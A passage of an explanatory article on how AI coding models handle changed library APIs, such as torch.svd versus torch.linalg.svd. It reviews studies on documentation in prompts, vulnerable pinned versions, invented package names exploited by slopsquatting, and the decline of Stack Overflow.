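Only a test of the returned values catches the mistake with `Vh`. PyTorch's documentation tests the old function by multiplying the three factors back together and measuring the distance from the original matrix. That distance is about 0.0000009, which is rounding error. The code above gives a much larger distance for a random 5-by-5 matrix.

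The wrong code passes with some test matrices. If `A` is diagonal, with 3, 2 and 1 on the diagonal, then $V$ is the identity matrix apart from possible minus signs, so transposing it changes nothing. The wrong code can also pass with a 2-by-2 matrix, because $V$ may be a reflection, and every 2-by-2 reflection equals its own transpose.

The test also shouldn't compare `U` and `V` with saved copies. Their columns can change sign without making the decomposition wrong, and PyTorch warns that different platforms may return different values.

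Small tests can't show what happens with large data. In *Difference of implementation between torch.svd and torch.linalg.svd*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user ran out of memory after replacing `torch.svd` with `torch.linalg.svd`. The matrix had one column and about 279 million rows. By default, `torch.svd` returns a `U` of the same size, which needs about 1.1 gigabytes, while `torch.linalg.svd` tries to build a square `U` with 279 million rows and columns, which would need about 310 petabytes. Another user suggested setting `full_matrices=False`.

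| Check | Example of an error it catches | Example of an error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Registry lookup | A package that doesn't exist | A harmful package that does |
| Signature check | `some=True` in the new function | `Vh` treated as `V` |
| Deprecation warning | A call to an outdated function that prints a warning | A call to `torch.svd`, if only the documentation mentions the deprecation |
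| Test of returned values | `Vh` treated as `V`, with a suitable matrix | Excessive memory use on large data |

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, measured how well a static check, which doesn't run the code, agrees with real tests. They gave GPT-5.4 a set of 724 Python tasks that use outside libraries and asked it to name a version for each library. They then installed those versions and ran the static check. About 77 per cent of the programs passed the check, but only 40 per cent of all the programs passed both the check and the tests. Of the 372 programs that failed the tests, 57 per cent ran but gave a wrong result. The check also raised false alarms, since more than a third of the programs it flagged passed the tests.

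A test is useful only if someone knows the right result. Mathematics defines that result for singular value decomposition but not for most business software, where the developer may have to compare the new program with an old one that people trust. Asking the model to write the tests is risky, because a model that mixes up `V` and `Vh` in the program may make the same mistake in the test.

### Putting the documentation in the prompt

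A developer can also try to prevent mistakes by giving the model current documentation. Many coding tools search for relevant pages and add them to the prompt, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. If the tool searches every time, it doesn't depend on the model to detect when its knowledge is out of date.

The prompt doesn't replace what the model learned in training, however. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the odds between two tokens depend on the difference between their scores:

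$$\frac{P(\text{old name})}{P(\text{new name})} = e^{\,s_{\text{old}} - s_{\text{new}}}$$

Suppose that without documentation, the old name's score is 3 points higher than the new name's, which makes the old name about 20 times as likely. If the documentation reduces the difference to 1 point, the old name is still 2.7 times as likely, so the model will usually write it even though the documentation had a large effect.

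*When LLMs Lag Behind*, by Ashik, Wang and colleagues (April 2026), tested how often models follow documentation. The team collected 270 real changes, all released after December 2023, to eight Python libraries. Of these, 45 were deprecations or removals, 128 were changes to existing functions and 97 were new functions. SciPy accounted for 118 and PyTorch for one. Eleven models, including GPT-4o mini and versions of CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, had to write a short example of each change.

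The team first used another model, GPT-5 mini, to judge whether the code had adopted the change at least partly. They then ran the code that passed this check, using the exact library version in which the change appeared.

| What the prompt contained | Adopted the change | Ran, of the code that adopted it | Adopted it and ran, of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the change | 74.6% | 42.55% | 34% |
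| The description and full documentation | 92.9% | 66.36% | 58% |
| The same, with instructions to reason first and check the result | about 95% | about 74% | 67% |

The middle two columns are the team's averages, and the last comes from its counts for all 2,970 attempts. Full documentation clearly helped, but about two in five attempts still produced no working code. "Ran" means only that the program finished without an error, so code that mistakes `Vh` for `V` when the matrix is square would count as a success.

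Changes to existing functions were the hardest for the models, which had to use a familiar name in an unfamiliar way. Even when the models had the documentation, only 58 per cent of the code that adopted these changes ran. For CodeLlama 13B, adding the documentation lowered the share that ran from 42 to 14 per cent.

Sometimes a model ignored the documentation. GPT-4o mini received the documentation for `unique_values`, a function introduced in NumPy 2.0, but called the older `np.unique` and used `unique_values` as a variable name. In another case, it chose the right new SciPy function and the right arguments but set one of them to `'genz-malek'`, apparently a misspelling of `'genz-malik'`. Running the program exposes the misspelling but not the use of `np.unique`, which still works.

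In the self-check, the model had to confirm that its code omitted the old function, included all required arguments and contained no invented ones. If any check failed, it had to rewrite the code. Among code that adopted the update, the share that ran rose from about 66 to 74 per cent when the prompt included both this step and the instruction to reason first. Most of the gain came from the self-check, which helped with changed and new functions but hardly at all with deprecated ones. The model could compare its code with the documentation, so the result doesn't mean that a model can find such mistakes from memory.

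All eleven models learned from text that ends in 2023, and most have fewer than 35 billion weights, so current models probably follow documentation better. Nearly half of the crashes that remained after the self-check were unrelated to the change in the library, and newer models make fewer ordinary programming mistakes.

### Which kind of information helps

In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models the different kinds of information in documentation separately. They looked for functions that had been added or changed in Python libraries since December 2023 and wrote tasks that need them. They kept a task only if the model under test had failed it three times without help and a stronger model could solve it with full information. To pass, a program had to run, call the right function and use it in the same way as a reference solution.

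These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion weights, on 1,670 tasks:

| Information about the function | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Description of what it does | 3.2% |
| Name and signature | 43.0% |
| Source code | 50.0% |
| Examples of its use | 67.2% |
| Examples, name and signature | 69.5% |
| All of the above | 71.4% |

An example shows a function's name, the order of its arguments and the form of its result. Once the model had examples, adding the signature raised its score on new functions only from 68.5 to 69.1 per cent. For functions whose signature had changed, the score rose from 61.2 to 71.4 per cent, perhaps because some examples did not use the argument that changed. Five other models, the largest with 32 billion weights, showed the same pattern.

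The researchers had generated the examples with a language model and used those same examples to build the tasks, which could have made the examples unusually helpful. Fresh examples lowered the scores but didn't change the main findings.

For `torch.svd`, the conversion code in PyTorch's documentation is probably the most useful thing to paste into a prompt, because it is an example that also shows the new argument and the label `Vh`.

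In practice, a tool must first find the right page. When Liu and colleagues replaced the correct information with the top five search results, the score with all four kinds of information fell from 71.4 to 51.0 per cent. Failed searches explain only part of this drop. On 960 tasks where the search found the right function, the score was still 6.4 points lower than with the correct information alone, possibly because the search returned only part of the information or because the other results distracted the model.

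Training can make a model better at using such information. The team trained the model on some functions and tested it on others. With full information about the new functions, ordinary fine-tuning raised its score from 71.3 to 82.8 per cent, and a method designed for retrieved documents raised it to 85.3. Without that information, neither version solved more than 2.3 per cent. The three model-editing methods brought no significant improvement. For functions that keep changing, these results favour leaving the details in documentation and training the model to apply them.

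### Old versions with known security flaws

A model often chooses library versions as well as functions. A line such as `requests==2.31.0` *pins* a library, so everyone who installs the program gets exactly that version. That version may have publicly known security flaws, which a developer can look up in databases of CVEs, the standard catalogue numbers for such flaws.

Wang and colleagues gave ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow. In one test, the models had to write a version number in a comment beside every imported library. Depending on the model, 37 to 56 per cent of the answers included at least one version with a known flaw. Between 63 and 75 per cent of the affected versions had a flaw rated high or critical. Most of the flaws were public before the model's training cutoff.

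The models mostly named the same few versions. For the library `requests`, 75 per cent of the version numbers they gave were 2.31.0, although PyPI has more than 50 releases of it. The typical version was 9 to 31 months older than the model's training cutoff, probably because older releases, like old function names, appear more often in the training text.

These figures overstate the models' responsibility. When a model gave no version, the researchers assumed the latest release as of February 2026 and counted its flaws too. Django 6.0.1, the most common vulnerable version, appeared 400 times across all ten models. Several of the models had training cutoffs in 2024, so those appearances must mostly have come from this rule. The study also included only libraries with at least one recorded flaw.

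A second test gives a rough idea of how much the models' own choices matter. GPT-5.4 had to list the libraries in a separate file, and it gave a version for only 6 per cent of them, compared with 95 per cent in the test with comments. Nearly all its libraries therefore counted at their latest release, yet 28 per cent of its answers still involved a known flaw, compared with 46 per cent in the test with comments. The 18-point difference is a better estimate of how much GPT-5.4's preference for old versions adds to the share of flawed answers.

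Old library versions can also prevent a program from running. Many depend on a module that Python 3.12 removed. For DeepSeek V3.2, the share of programs that passed the static check fell from 91 per cent on Python 3.10 to 34 per cent on 3.12. Models also invented some version numbers. Several wrote `opencv-python==4.8.0`, but that library's version numbers have a fourth part, as in 4.8.0.74.

Telling the models to avoid vulnerable versions barely helped, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's share of affected answers rose slightly, from 50.5 to 54.8 per cent. Giving the models a list of safer versions worked much better, cutting the share of affected answers to 11–28 per cent across all ten models. The share of Sonnet's programs that passed their tests also rose, from 7 to 46 per cent. An ordinary program can check a vulnerability database before anyone installs the library, which a model can't do if it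 hasn't seen the database.

### Packages that don't exist

Models sometimes recommend packages that nobody has published. An attacker can publish harmful code under such a name, and the code then runs on the computer of anyone who follows the recommendation. Security researchers call this attack *slopsquatting*.

The standard measurement comes from Spracklen and others, who tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2 per cent of the packages that commercial models named didn't exist, and 21.7 per cent of those named by open models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test with the same questions on five newer models and updated the results in November 2026:

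| Model | Invented packages, as a share of all packages named | Answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks last by one measure and first by the other because it gave no usable code for nearly a third of the questions. The lowest rate in the older study was GPT-4 Turbo's 3.6 per cent, so commercial models had hardly improved. The open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the closed ones. It is much larger than many of the open models in the older study, so its result doesn't show that small open models have caught up.

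Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported higher rates because they relied on outdated lists of packages and counted some correct code as wrong. A Python package can have different names for installation and import. Programmers install `opencv-python` but write `import cv2`, so a simple lookup of `cv2` can wrongly report the package as missing. For the new version, Churilov checked every name in two ways on two days and allowed for known differences between installation and import names. Every model's rate fell by about a fifth.

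104 of the invented names came from all five models, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' models. Such registrations still seem to be rare. Churilov's list of invented names was accidentally public for six months, during which people registered real packages under about 1 per cent of them. The rate was the same for names that had never been public. But at least 23 of the names that the models suggested had once belonged to malware that the registries removed, and someone registered malware under another after the test.

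A registry lookup stops working once an attacker has registered the invented name, because the package then exists. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) therefore adds a second step, in which a classifier checks the package's name and registry record for suspicious signs. The paper also found that the risk depends heavily on the request. Models running on a developer's own computer invented packages in 0 to 10 per cent of cases for routine tasks, but in 40 to 73 per cent for prompts designed to provoke it.

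### Why a citation doesn't reveal the source

If a model cites PyTorch's page on `torch.linalg.svd`, the developer can check the code against that page, as long as it is for the installed version. But even if the page supports the code, it may not be why the model wrote that code.

GPT-4o mini wrote the older function even though its prompt included the documentation for `unique_values`. If it had linked to that documentation, the link would have been real and relevant, but the code would still have followed the older pattern.

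A developer can test whether the model's code depends on a supplied page by changing a detail in the page, such as the name of an argument, and asking again. If the code changes to match, it depends on the page. If it stays the same, the model probably relied on its weights for that detail. No equally simple test exists for documents that the model saw only in training.

The model's own explanation also may not show why it wrote the code. Suppose it says it chose `torch.linalg.svd` because PyTorch deprecated the old function in 2021. The deprecation may be real, and may even be why the model chose the new function. But a model that wrote the new name only because the surrounding code already used `torch.linalg` could give the same explanation.

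### The public record

Registries, documentation and source code come from library maintainers, but much practical knowledge comes from people asking each other questions. The thread about running out of memory, for example, connects an error that users see to a default setting they may not have noticed. A developer with the same problem today might ask a model and get the same advice, but nobody else could find the conversation.

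del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, estimated how far ChatGPT reduced posting on Stack Overflow. They compared it with four sites that they expected ChatGPT to affect less. Two were programming sites, the Russian version of Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. The other two, Mathematics and MathOverflow, were about mathematics, which ChatGPT did badly at the time. Their model was

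$$\log(\text{posts}_{p,t}) = \alpha_p + \lambda_t + \beta\,T_{p,t} + \varepsilon_{p,t}$$

Here $\alpha_p$ accounts for the usual size of each site $p$, and $\lambda_t$ for anything that affected all the sites in week $t$, such as holidays. $T$ is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so $\beta$ measures the extra change on Stack Overflow. The unexplained remainder is $\varepsilon$.

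Over the first six months, posting was on average 15 per cent lower than the comparison sites would predict, and by the end it was about 25 per cent lower. The actual number of posts fell further, from about 60,000 to 40,000 a week. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues consider 25 per cent a lower bound, since some users of the other sites had probably turned to ChatGPT too. Beginners and experts both posted less, and the votes posts received hardly changed, so ChatGPT wasn't replacing only poor questions.

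The decline since then has been much steeper. Wang and colleagues report about 183,000 questions a month in 2020 and no more than 18,239 in any month of 2025. Productics' newsletter article *Public Knowledge Will Survive in Exactly One Place* reports that users asked 108,563 questions in November 2022 and that the monthly number fell by 94 per cent over the next three years. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Stack Overflow's Decline Signals a Bigger AI Knowledge Problem* reports a fall of 76 per cent since ChatGPT's release. That figure is probably out of date, because it would leave about 26,000 questions a month, more than in any month of 2025.

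Some researchers fear that programming knowledge is becoming private. When people ask a company's model questions, the company may keep the conversations and train on them, but its competitors and the public can't. INET Oxford's *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing* quotes del Rio-Chanona and her colleagues, who call this "a significant shift of knowledge from public to private domains" and expect it to favour the companies that attracted users first. Researchers at the University of Auckland add that experts may stop contributing because readers can no longer tell their answers from generated ones.

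Posting on Stack Overflow had already fallen from about 110,000 to 60,000 posts a week between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates a faster fall in questions to June 2020 and describes moderators who closed questions more and more quickly. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* says developers began moving to Discord and Telegram groups around the same time. Conversations there are often hard to search from outside, so some knowledge had left the public web before language models could answer programming questions well. *gen ai snake eating its own tail* (2026) accepts that the decline began earlier but argues that AI sped it up considerably, which fits the comparison with other sites.

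Fewer questions on Stack Overflow aren't necessarily a loss. In Coding Horror's *You Can't "Vibe Code" Love*, Stack Overflow co-founder Jeff Atwood argues that 98 per cent of programmers should never need to ask or answer a question there, because a search should already find the answer. He also credits language models with solving the problem of duplicate questions, which had seemed to him almost impossible to solve.

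In *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI*, Vincent and Pham take a position between the two, calling the situation a "quasi-enclosure". Companies collect what programmers teach their coding tools, but also return much of the value to the public through models that are cheap or free. More people can now fix bugs and build software, so the total amount of useful knowledge may be growing. But a company, unlike a public archive, can raise its prices or withdraw a model at any time. Vincent and Pham therefore want rules or company policies that move more of this data into public collections.

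Their account fits the evidence better than either extreme, but the Stack Overflow figures can't confirm it because they count posts, not what people learn or build. Most of the checks on `torch.svd` rely on the registry, the installed library and its documentation, which are still public, and not on Stack Overflow. Tests of the models themselves are more vulnerable to the site's decline. Wang and colleagues built theirs from Stack Overflow questions with accepted answers, and of the 1,000 they used, 313 date from 2020 and only 40 from 2025.
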